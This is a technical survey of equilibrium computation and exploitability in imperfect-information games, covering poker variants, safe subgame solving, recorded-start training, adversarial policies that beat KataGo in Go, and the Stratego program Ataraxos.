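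CFR also keeps its guarantee in some games without perfect recall, such as those that Čermák and colleagues call well-formed. In these games, players may confuse only situations with similar histories, and the payoffs that follow must match closely. Such results matter because developers sometimes deliberately make programs forget. Tewolde and colleagues note that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em discarded unimportant details of the past to make room for a finer description of the present. In general, however, deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies is very hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that even the approximate version is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP. The same is true for two-player zero-sum games in which one player has perfect recall.

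### Teams with private information

A team whose members know different things behaves like one player who forgets. Carminati and colleagues formalize this with a coordinator who plays for every member of the team. When the move passes to a teammate, the coordinator forgets whatever only the previous member knew.

In one example, only the first of two teammates sees a random bit. That player then sends a one-bit message that everyone can read, and the second teammate and an opponent each guess the bit. The team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If the message reveals the bit, the opponent can read it too. If the teammates randomise independently, the best they can guarantee is a 1/4 chance of winning, for example by sending a random message and guessing at random.

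They do better by tossing a coin together before the game. On heads, the first teammate sends the true bit. On tails, the first teammate sends the opposite bit and the second reverses it. The second teammate is then always right. The opponent doesn't know how the coin landed, so they learn nothing from the message and guess wrong half the time. The team wins 1/2 of its games. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the value rises from −1/2 to 0.

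Measuring exploitability one player at a time can miss gains that teammates could make together. When all three players act at random, none can gain by switching alone, so the sum of their individual gains is zero and they are in a Nash equilibrium. But if the teammates switch together, with the first sending the true bit and the second believing it, they win half their games against the random opponent. A tester can detect this gain by treating the team as a single player. The result for two-player zero-sum games then applies, provided the teammates can agree on a joint plan before each game.

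Solving the team's game is harder than solving a game with perfect recall, and finding an equilibrium in mixed strategies is NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues convert it into an equivalent game with perfect recall, so that methods such as CFR work. The converted game can be exponentially larger. A more compact version grows at most in proportion to $|H|(b+1)^{k+1}$, where $|H|$ is the number of positions in the original game, $b$ is the largest number of actions at any decision, and $k$ measures how much some teammates can know that others don't. In their experiments, the compact version was much faster to solve when $k$ was small.

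## What zero exploitability leaves open in hidden-information games

A strategy with zero exploitability earns at least the value of the game, on average, against every opponent. It may still play badly after an opponent's mistake, and it may win far less from a weak opponent than a player who adapts would. It may also be one of many equilibrium strategies that behave differently. When the game has hidden information, a trainer can't safely improve the strategy one position at a time.

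### Play after an opponent's mistake

Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, describe a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard deck. The first player can quit, in which case nobody pays anything, or offer the second player $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Neither player sees the card. The first player's average payoffs in dollars are:

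| | Second player guesses the ace of spades | Second player guesses another card |
|---|---|---|
| **Quit** | 0 | 0 |
| **Offer** | −19.23 | −980.77 |

The first player should quit, so the value of the game is 0. Once the first player quits, the second player's guess has no effect on the payoff. The first player can't gain by making an offer instead, because an offer loses money on average against either guess. Quitting paired with either guess therefore has zero exploitability, even though guessing the ace of spades is wrong 51 times out of 52. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game by linear programming with Gambit, a game theory program, it returned the equilibrium in which the second player guesses the ace of spades.

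The second player loses nothing by following the bad equilibrium unless the first player mistakenly offers. In that case, as Farina (2024) points out in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, a program that followed it would win less than $20 on average instead of more than $980.

A player's exploitability does not depend on their choices in positions that their own earlier actions rule out, because no opponent can take the game there. Choices in a position that an opponent can reach only by a mistake increase exploitability only if they are bad enough to make the mistake profitable. In Guess-the-Ace, the first player loses $980.77 by making an offer if the second player guesses sensibly. The wrong guess reduces that loss by $961.54, but the offer still loses money, so the guess does not make the second player exploitable. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect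 Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) describes the general weakness that an equilibrium strategy may give back everything it gained from an opponent's error.

Equilibrium strategies can also include odd plays in positions that come up regularly. Miltersen and Sørensen solved a three-card poker game that allows one raise. In their solution, the first player checks with the highest card, and the second player bluffs a third of the time with the lowest. The first player then calls instead of raising, even though the highest card is certain to win. Raising would earn more against an opponent who sometimes calls raises, but a sensible opponent would fold, so exploitability is still zero.

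### Stricter kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists have proposed several stricter definitions of equilibrium to exclude such play. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to be an equilibrium in every subgame, which is a self-contained part of the game that starts from a single position both players can identify. In chess, every position starts a subgame. In Guess-the-Ace, the players never know which card is on top, so the only subgame is the whole game. The equilibrium with the wrong guess is therefore subgame perfect.

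Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium (1975) allows for mistakes. Suppose every player must choose every available action with probability at least $\varepsilon$. A trembling-hand equilibrium is a strategy pair that equilibria of this altered game approach as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. In Guess-the-Ace, the first player must make an offer with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the sensible guess earns the second player at least $961.54\,\varepsilon$ more on average than the wrong one. The second player therefore chooses it as often as the rule allows, and in the limit always chooses it. Selten showed that every game written as a matrix has such an equilibrium, and that it is always a Nash equilibrium, as *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes. In a two-player zero-sum game, it therefore has zero exploitability.

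David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) instead adds beliefs. At each information set, a player assigns a probability to each position they might be in, and their strategy must be optimal from there on given those probabilities. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of beliefs calculated from strategies that use every action. Without this condition, the second player in Guess-the-Ace could justify guessing the ace of spades by believing that an offer means it is on top. But the first player hasn't seen the card, so an offer made by mistake is no evidence about it. The only consistent belief is that the ace of spades has a 1 in 52 chance of being on top, so the second player must guess another card.

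These definitions exclude different mistakes. Sequential equilibrium allows the timid call in the poker example because it assumes the opponent will make no more mistakes. Excluding dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, does require the raise, and it also rules out the wrong guess in Guess-the-Ace. But suppose the first player can give the second player another $1,000 after the guess. The wrong guess is then no longer dominated, because the first player might give the extra money only after a wrong guess, but sequential equilibrium still excludes it.

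Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, meets both requirements. Players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not for their own. Ganzfried (2026) gives an example in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. A player can take 1 immediately, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. Selten's definition, applied to each decision separately, requires the player to take 1 immediately, because continuing earns only $1-\varepsilon$ if they might later choose 0 by mistake. Quasi-perfect equilibrium permits either choice.

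*Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, by Farina and Sandholm, develops an equilibrium refinement in which only the opponent can make mistakes. It is meant for programs that don't make mistakes but play people who do.

In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, algorithms can find all these kinds of equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Ganzfried adds extensive-form proper equilibrium, in which a worse mistake at a decision must be far less likely than a better action. In the example above, the probability of continuing and the probability of continuing and then choosing 1 both shrink to zero, but their ratio approaches 1. The algorithm must calculate this ratio before taking the limit, because two probabilities of zero don't determine what the player should do after continuing.

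Kroer and colleagues put the practical limit for linear programming at roughly $10^8$ positions. For larger games, they fixed a small minimum probability for every action and ran an iterative method on the altered game. The resulting strategies played much better at rarely reached information sets, and the method converged about as fast overall as before. But with a fixed minimum, players keep making some mistakes, so the result is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

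### Kuhn poker's family of equilibria

A game can have many equilibrium strategies, even if neither player makes a mistake. In Kuhn poker, each player puts 1 in the pot and is dealt one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can check or bet 1. After a bet, the second player can fold or call. After a check, the second player can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet 1, after which the first player can fold or call.

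The first player has an equilibrium strategy for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/3. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the probabilities:

| First player's card | Bet at the start | Call a bet after checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | $\alpha$ | 0 |
| **Queen** | 0 | $1/3 + \alpha$ |
| **King** | $3\alpha$ | 1 |

The second player's frequencies are fixed:

| Second player's card | Bet after a check | Call a bet |
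|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Queen** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **King** | 1 | 1 |

The first player bets three times as often with a king as with a jack, so a second player with a queen earns the same by calling as by folding, as in the one-card game in the previous section. As $\alpha$ rises, the first player bets more often with a king, so a larger share of the checks come from queens. The first player must then call more often with a queen to keep the second player from bluffing with every jack.

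Against the second player's equilibrium strategy, the first player earns −1 on average with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and 7/6 with a king, whatever the value of $\alpha$. These average to −1/18, the value of the game.

Every strategy in the family has zero exploitability, and each forms an equilibrium with the second player's strategy because equilibria are interchangeable. But the strategies play differently. With $\alpha = 0$, the first player never bets at the start, while with $\alpha = 1/3$ they always bet with a king and bluff with a jack a third of the time.

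The first player's equilibrium strategies also earn different amounts against a weak opponent. Suppose the second player never bets and always folds to a bet. The first player then earns an average of $2\alpha - 1$ with a jack, 0 with a queen and 1 with a king, for an overall average of $2\alpha/3$. The choice of equilibrium therefore changes the first player's winnings by up to 2/9 per hand, although always betting would win 1 per hand. There is an error in the paper by Murgoci and colleagues, who say they used $\alpha = 1/3$ but report 0.067 against this opponent, which matches $\alpha = 0.1$.

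### Solving part of a game

A chess program can solve an endgame without knowing how the players reached it. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a game called Coin Toss to show why this fails with hidden information. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can sell the coin or play. Selling earns the first player 0.50 on average if the coin is heads and −0.50 if it is tails. If the first player plays, the second player guesses the side, and the first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

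If the second player always guesses heads, the first player sells heads for 0.50 and plays tails for 1, averaging 0.75. If the second player always guesses tails, the first player plays heads for 1 and sells tails for −0.50, averaging 0.25. If the second player guesses heads with probability 1/4, playing earns 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so the first player averages 0. The second player can't do better, because the first player can always sell and average 0. A second player who guesses heads with probability $h$ has a shortfall of $|h - 1/4|$.

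If selling instead earns 0.50 for tails and −0.50 for heads, the best probability of guessing heads becomes 3/4, even though the guessing part of the game hasn't changed. The correct strategy for guessing depends on payoffs in a part of the game that the players didn't enter.

Knowing the correct beliefs doesn't solve the problem. At equilibrium, the first player must play equally often with heads and tails. Otherwise the second player would always guess the likelier side, and the first player would stop playing with that side. The second player should therefore believe that heads and tails are equally likely. With those beliefs, every strategy in the guessing part averages 0 for the second player when that part is taken alone, so always guessing heads is optimal there. In the whole game, always guessing heads loses 0.75 on average if the first player exploits it. The second player has to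 guess heads a quarter of the time because any other frequency would let the first player profit by choosing when to play.

This problem arises when poker programs refine a strategy during play. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so developers first solve a smaller version of the game to get a rough strategy, called a blueprint. During play, the program computes a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it has reached.

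In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has the first player play three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The second player guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits the rest, which pays the first player 1. The simplest method, unsafe solving, assumes that the first player followed the blueprint. Heads then has probability 3/5, so the second player always guesses heads. This is worse than the blueprint:

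| Second player's method | Probability of guessing heads | First player's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 tails and 1/4 forfeit | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Optimal play | 1/4 | 0 |

A solving method is safe if it guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Resolving achieves this by adding a choice to the part being solved. Before the guess, the first player can opt out and collect what playing would have earned against the blueprint, which is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. If the second player always guessed heads, a first player with tails would decline to opt out and win 1. The solver's strategy must therefore give the first player no more than the blueprint did with either side of the coin. If the second player never forfeits, this means guessing heads with a probability between 1/2 and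 3/4. But Resolving may simply return the blueprint, forfeits included. Maxmargin maximizes the smaller of the improvements over the blueprint for heads and tails, which means guessing heads with probability 5/8.

Neither method can reach the optimal 1/4, because a first player with heads would then earn 0.50 by playing, and the blueprint allowed only 0. But that player could have sold the coin for 0.50, so letting them earn the same amount by playing doesn't leave the second player worse off. Brown and Sandholm's Reach subgame solving therefore raises the opt-out payment for heads to 0.50, which extends the allowed range down to 1/4.

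A program must not use the same allowance twice. Suppose a public coin toss sends the game to one of two identical guessing parts after the first player chooses to play. If the second player refines only one part, it can let a first player with heads earn up to 1 there, because the other part still gives 0 and playing averages 0.50, no more than selling. If the second player refines both and allows 1 in each, playing earns 1, more than selling. The two allowances must therefore add up to at most 1.

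These techniques were an important part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Safety is relative to the blueprint, so a safe method can still return a very exploitable strategy if the blueprint is poor. Unsafe solving has no such guarantee, but Brown and Sandholm found that it sometimes produced strategies with low exploitability.

### Starting training from recorded positions

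The same problem can occur even when trainers don't solve any part of the game separately. In long games such as StarCraft, a self-play program may take a very long time to reach the positions where the important choices come up. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions in recorded play and prove that this can change the equilibrium the program learns.

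In their counterexample, the first player secretly chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, and the second player then chooses without seeing it. The first player's payoffs are:

| | Second player chooses $a_1$ | Second player chooses $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses $a_1$** | −1 | 1 |
| **First player chooses $a_2$** | 1 | −10 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose $a_1$ with probability 11/13, and the value is −9/13. Suppose the recorded players chose at random. In the training games that start at the second player's move, the first player has then chosen $a_1$ half the time, whatever the first player is now learning to do. Against that mix, $a_1$ earns the second player 0 on average and $a_2$ earns 4.5. The second player can't tell these games from ordinary ones, so even a few of them make $a_2$ the better choice against the equilibrium strategy, and the original equilibrium is no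 longer an equilibrium of the training game.

If every training game starts from a recorded position, the second player should always choose $a_2$, and the first player's best reply is always $a_1$. In the original game, the second player could then gain 2 by switching to $a_1$, so the average of the two players' gains is 1. In the experiment, this average settled above 0.7.

The proposed correction is to tell both players, through an extra input to the network, whether the game began normally or from a recorded position. The network can then learn a separate strategy for each case, and after training its developers use the one for normal starts. Lanier and colleagues prove that this strategy is an equilibrium of the original game if training reaches an equilibrium of the game with the extra input. Some training games must start normally, or the network never learns that case. The correction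 worked in the counterexample when half the games started normally.

Recorded starts helped most when exploration was hard. In one version of four-card Goofspiel, players had to walk 20 steps across a grid to make each move, with no steps to spare. Ordinary self-play learned essentially nothing, staying at an exploitability of about 6, while training with recorded starts kept improving. Lanier and colleagues saw no clear bias in Goofspiel or Kuhn poker, even when every game started from a recorded position. Both games are small, though, and in larger ones a trainer usually can't calculate exploitability to check for bias.

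### Playing weak opponents

Equilibrium strategies can also be too cautious. Murgoci and colleagues note that a poker session may last hundreds or thousands of hands, yet most strong programs play each hand as if it were the first against that opponent. They calculated what equilibrium play earns in Kuhn poker against several fixed opponents, including a "nit", who bets and calls only with a king, and a "maniac", who always bluffs with a jack and always calls with a queen. A player who exploited them perfectly could win 0.25 per hand from either, but equilibrium play wins exactly 0 when averaged over both seats.

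This happens because both opponents use only actions that the equilibrium also uses, but in the wrong proportions. When a player mixes two actions at equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff against the equilibrium opponent, so choosing one too often doesn't lower the player's expected payoff. Equilibrium play gains only when an opponent chooses an action that is worse than the alternatives, such as folding a king.

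Murgoci and colleagues trained AlphaExploitem to adapt. Part of its network, a transformer, reads the earlier hands against the same opponent, and the program trains against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. These are its average winnings per hand:

| Opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem | AlphaExploitem without earlier hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, seen in training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
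| Leduc poker, new | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Reading the earlier hands accounts for about half of AlphaExploitem's winnings in Leduc poker and most of them in Kuhn poker. Murgoci and colleagues note that it also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player and present this as evidence that it plays soundly, but the evidence is weak because the nit and the maniac also break even against an equilibrium player. The paper doesn't measure AlphaExploitem's own exploitability, and nearly all the weak opponents in the tests play the same way throughout, so they don't try to take advantage of its adjustments.

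The usual objection to leaving equilibrium is that it makes a player exploitable, as any departure from uniform play does in rock-paper-scissors. Farina notes that professional poker players quickly exploit such departures, so equilibrium play is often the safe choice against them.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, measured part of this loss in Leduc poker. Their program learns to predict the opponent's actions and moves further from equilibrium when the opponent is more exploitable. Against 12 weak opponents, it won an average of 0.106 more per hand than equilibrium play. Most of that gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against whom it won 0.821 more; the average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04. It did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12, and lost 0.050 more per hand against an equilibrium player.

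Caen and colleagues created these opponents by changing only the proportions in which an equilibrium strategy mixes its actions. As in Kuhn poker, equilibrium play won almost nothing from them, with results between −0.047 and 0.041 per hand, even though a perfect player could win 1.26 per hand from one of them.

A player can sometimes exploit weak opponents without risk. One way is to choose among equilibrium strategies, as with the first player's $\alpha$ in Kuhn poker. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) describe another way, in which the player starts with equilibrium play and tracks how much the opponent loses through mistakes. The player can then risk up to that amount on exploiting the opponent and still expect at least the value of the game overall. But an opponent who only mixes in the wrong proportions loses nothing to equilibrium play. Every equilibrium strategy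 in Kuhn poker breaks even with the nit across the two seats, so a program can beat the nit only with a strategy that some other opponent could exploit.

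## Estimating exploitability in large games

Exploitability can be calculated exactly only when a computer can work through the whole game. In larger games, testers search for opponents that beat the program, and the results of the best one they find give a lower bound on its exploitability. This can't show that a program is at equilibrium, because the search may have missed a better opponent. It has shown that Go programs far stronger than any human are highly exploitable.

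### Walking the game tree

To measure exploitability, a program needs a best response to each player's strategy. With perfect recall, it can find one without listing every complete plan, by working backwards through the game tree:

1. Weight every course of play by the probability that chance and the fixed opponent's actions lead there, as counterfactual regret minimisation does.
2. At each of the responder's last information sets, add up the weighted payoffs of each action over all the situations in the set. Keep the action with the highest total.
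3. Treat those choices as settled, and repeat for the decisions before them until the start of the game.

In the poker game with one hidden card, the first player folds or bets, and the second player then folds or calls. Suppose the first player bets with either card and the second player calls half the time. After a bet, high and low cards have weight 1/2 each, so the second player loses 1 by folding and breaks even on average by calling. The second player's best response is therefore to call. Against the second player's strategy, the first player earns 1.5 on average by betting with a high card and −0.5 by betting with a low one. Both beat folding, which loses 1, so the first player's best response is to bet with either card, which earns 0.5 on average. The exploitability of the pair is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

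The walk visits each course of play once for each player, so its cost depends on the size of the tree. The table below combines the games that Yu and colleagues used to test NashPG with figures from Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*:

| Game | Information sets | Game states | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | – | Exact |
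| Leduc poker | 936 | 9,457 | Exact |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | Exact |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 board | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | Exact |
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 52.4 million | 1.31 billion | Exact |
| Liar's dice, five six-sided dice each | at least 2.9 × 10²⁰ | – | Lower bound |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em, 16 actions | at least 1.3 × 10²⁰ | – | Lower bound |
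| Battleship | at least 2.9 × 10³⁵ | – | Lower bound |

In phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, players can't see each other's marks or stones. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied square loses the turn. Hiding the moves gives even a nine-square board billions of states. Fan and Farina describe the 3 × 3 board and the two five-sided dice as the largest versions they could measure with a reasonable amount of computing.

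Poker researchers have measured exploitability exactly in much larger games. In 2011, Michael Johanson and colleagues published a faster method that steps only through the public events (the bets and shared cards) and evaluates all the private hands together at each point. This made exact measurement possible in limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets. The program Cepheus later solved that game using a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, with a remaining exploitability of less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand.

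The method works because a hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, by contrast, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*). No-limit hold'em has few hands but too many betting sequences for a complete walk, and Go has no hidden information but too many positions, roughly 10¹⁷².

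### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A strategy's shortfall depends on its worst opponent, so a test against any opponent $y$ gives a lower bound:

$$e_1(x) \;\ge\; v - x^\top A y.$$

The tester needs to know the value $v$, which is usually unknown for one seat of a large game. But if the players alternate seats, the value of the combined game is 0, so the program is exploitable if any opponent has a positive average score against it. When a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, an opponent that wins a fraction $w$ of its games shows that the shortfall is at least $2w - 1$, out of a possible 1.

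If an opponent wins 60% of its games against the program, over enough games to rule out luck, the program's strategy is not part of any Nash equilibrium. A win rate of 50% or less proves nothing, because the resulting lower bound on exploitability is zero or negative, and exploitability is never negative. The program may have no weaknesses, or the opponent may have failed to find them.

Lower bounds on exploitability are also unreliable for ranking programs. If a test shows that one program's exploitability is at least 0.1 and another's is at least 0.2, the first may be less exploitable, or its weaknesses may be harder for that test to find.

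Local best response, introduced by Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling in 2017, is a test for poker programs that takes little computation. The tester knows the program's strategy, so it can work out from the program's bets how likely each hidden hand is. At each turn, it compares folding, calling and a few sizes of bet, assuming that nobody will bet again, and picks the best. This is a crude way to play, but it is a legal strategy, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Leading no-limit programs of the time, which had done well against one another in competitions, lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to it, about four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

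Local best response relies on knowledge of poker, so it can't be used for games like Go, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

**Learned best responses.** Finbarr Timbers and colleagues replaced that knowledge with reinforcement learning. Their method freezes the program and trains a new player against it. The new player uses tree search and predicts the frozen program's replies from that program's own strategy. In Go, the new player won 90% of its games against a copy of the self-play program AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions per move. These win rates imply shortfalls of at least 0.8 and 0.3.

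*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts this compute-intensive training with MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly. Finding such a situation is quicker than training an opponent, but it proves less, because an error raises exploitability only if an opponent can profitably steer the game to it.

### How recent papers use these tests

For their three largest games, Yu and colleagues trained a best response against each finished program for 10,000 updates, using the same network design and training budget each time. They state that the results are lower bounds on exploitability. They also played NashPG against each of its rivals for 1,024 games per match. In no-limit hold'em, NashPG beat neural fictitious self-play by an average of 0.163 per game and magnetic mirror descent by 0.111. In Battleship, its lead over magnetic mirror descent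 was 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.007 across five runs, so the two performed about equally.

The two kinds of test ranked the programs in broadly the same order, which Yu and colleagues take as some evidence that the learned responses are informative. But a match also gives only a lower bound, and only on the loser's shortfall. If the seats are balanced, NashPG's win of 0.163 per game shows that neural fictitious self-play's shortfall was at least about that much, but it gives no information about NashPG's own shortfall.

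Fan and Farina used exact measurement to study a weakness in the training. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower an action's probability according to its advantage, which is how much more the action earns than the policy's average from the same position. The standard estimator, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the step-to-step changes in predicted value over one sampled game, usually giving later steps less weight.

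This works less well when the players have to keep randomising. In matching pennies, suppose the first player shows heads and the second player, who can't see the coin, chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Heads earns 0 on average, so its true advantage is 0. Even perfect value predictions stay at 0 after the first move and then jump to 1 or −1 after the second. With full weight on later steps, GAE gives an advantage of 1 or −1 instead of 0. This noise would vanish if the second player could see the coin, since they would always choose the same reply to heads. Because the coin is hidden, equilibrium requires them to randomise, so the noise remains however long training lasts.

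Fan and Farina's estimator, Q-boosting, compares each later step with the predicted value of the action the player took, instead of the average over all actions. If the predictions are perfect, every later term is zero and the estimate is exact. Fan and Farina prove that its mean squared error is smaller than GAE's if the predictions are accurate enough. In matching pennies, a prediction error below 1/4 is sufficient.

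The training method VRPO reached an exact exploitability more than 15% lower than each of four tuned rivals in the 3 × 3 dark hex, phantom tic-tac-toe and small liar's dice games, with five runs per method. It needed about 5% more computation. In no-limit hold'em, where exploitability could not be measured, VRPO won 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the strong program Slumbot over a million hands, with a stated uncertainty of 19 thousandths. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The results in the smaller games are evidence that VRPO gets closer to equilibrium, while the hold'em result shows at most that Slumbot is slightly exploitable.

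### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether strength implies low exploitability, because the best programs are far stronger than people. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move, and KataGo needs about 64 visits to play better than any human.

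Victim-play trains a new network, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It can query that network on any position but can't see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, so it first plays early versions of KataGo and then stronger ones, with more search.

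The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against a version of KataGo that could not pass until passing could no longer change the result. This adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and captured it, because KataGo doesn't recognize the threat until too late. It used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*.

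Amateurs beat both adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This is a rock-paper-scissors cycle at a superhuman level of play. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make cycles a problem only early in training.

Nobody thought KataGo played perfectly, but its exploitability was surprisingly high. An adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits implies an exploitability of at least 0.946 if the players alternate colours, compared with 1 for a player who always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors. By this measure, KataGo at this setting was almost as exploitable as a player can be, despite being much stronger than any human.

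### Defences in Go

Each of the defences tried so far blocked the known adversary and then lost to a new one. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from them, rising to a few tenths of a percent as players found new versions of the attack.
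- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. If the old design caused the weakness, the new one might not have it.

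The table gives the win rates of the adversaries, including those that Wang and colleagues trained against the original program. The last column applies the formula $2w - 1$, assuming alternating colours and ignoring sampling error:

| KataGo version | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Shortfall at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | None | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | 0.946 |
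| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| December 2023, added positions | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| December 2023, added positions | 65,536 | 27% | No bound |
| May 2024, added positions | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | No bound |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the project. That number gives no bound on exploitability, because even a perfect player could lose up to half its games when the colours alternate. The same is true of the 42% figure, though it's hard to believe that a perfect player would lose that often to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

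The results for the December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo show how loose these bounds can be. The later version was stronger and had seen more examples of the attack, but the adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits rose from 27% to 56%. This doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo became more exploitable, because Tseng and colleagues had trained a new adversary that was better at finding its weaknesses.

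The defences did have some effect. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. Attacks on the defended programs generally took more computing, but the adversaries still needed far less than the programs they beat. The one that won 81% used less than 5% of the defended program's training computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

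Most of the successful attacks are variations on the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, noted that the attack on the transformer and one of the attacks that Tseng and colleagues had named separately were still ring attacks. People recognise the variations easily, but the programs apparently learn each one separately. The "gift" attack is not a variation on the ring. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The attack won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

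Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions may never exploit a shared blind spot, so neither copy learns to avoid it. They suggest that PSRO, or the regularised training behind DeepNash, might find such attacks and train agents to resist them, but they didn't test either method.

### Ataraxos and match records in Stratego

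*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at expert level, which aims for an approximate equilibrium without search. It won 84% of its games against top human players and 97% against other programs, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'*. But Sokota and colleagues say the best humans remained stronger than every program until their own, Ataraxos.

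Ataraxos trains two networks from scratch by self-play, one to arrange the pieces and one to move them. A penalty pulls both networks towards random play. The penalty and the size of the updates start large and shrink as the program improves. The program stays weak if the penalty shrinks too slowly. When the penalty shrinks too quickly, the program improves fast at first but stops randomising enough, and Sokota and colleagues found that this often made it easy to exploit.

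Ataraxos also searches before each move. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves each to estimate the value of each move. It then makes one more training update, for this position only, and samples its move from the updated strategy. The predictions rely on the assumption that the opponent has been playing as Ataraxos would. The same kind of assumption made unsafe solving fail in the Coin Toss game, but Ataraxos keeps its new strategy close to the one it learned in training, so a wrong prediction can do less damage.

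The two playing networks trained for a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and the guessing network trained for four days on four of them. Training took about 3,100 processor-hours in total and cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, about 1/30 as many as the earlier program that Sokota and colleagues use for comparison, and its computing cost was roughly 1/500 as high.

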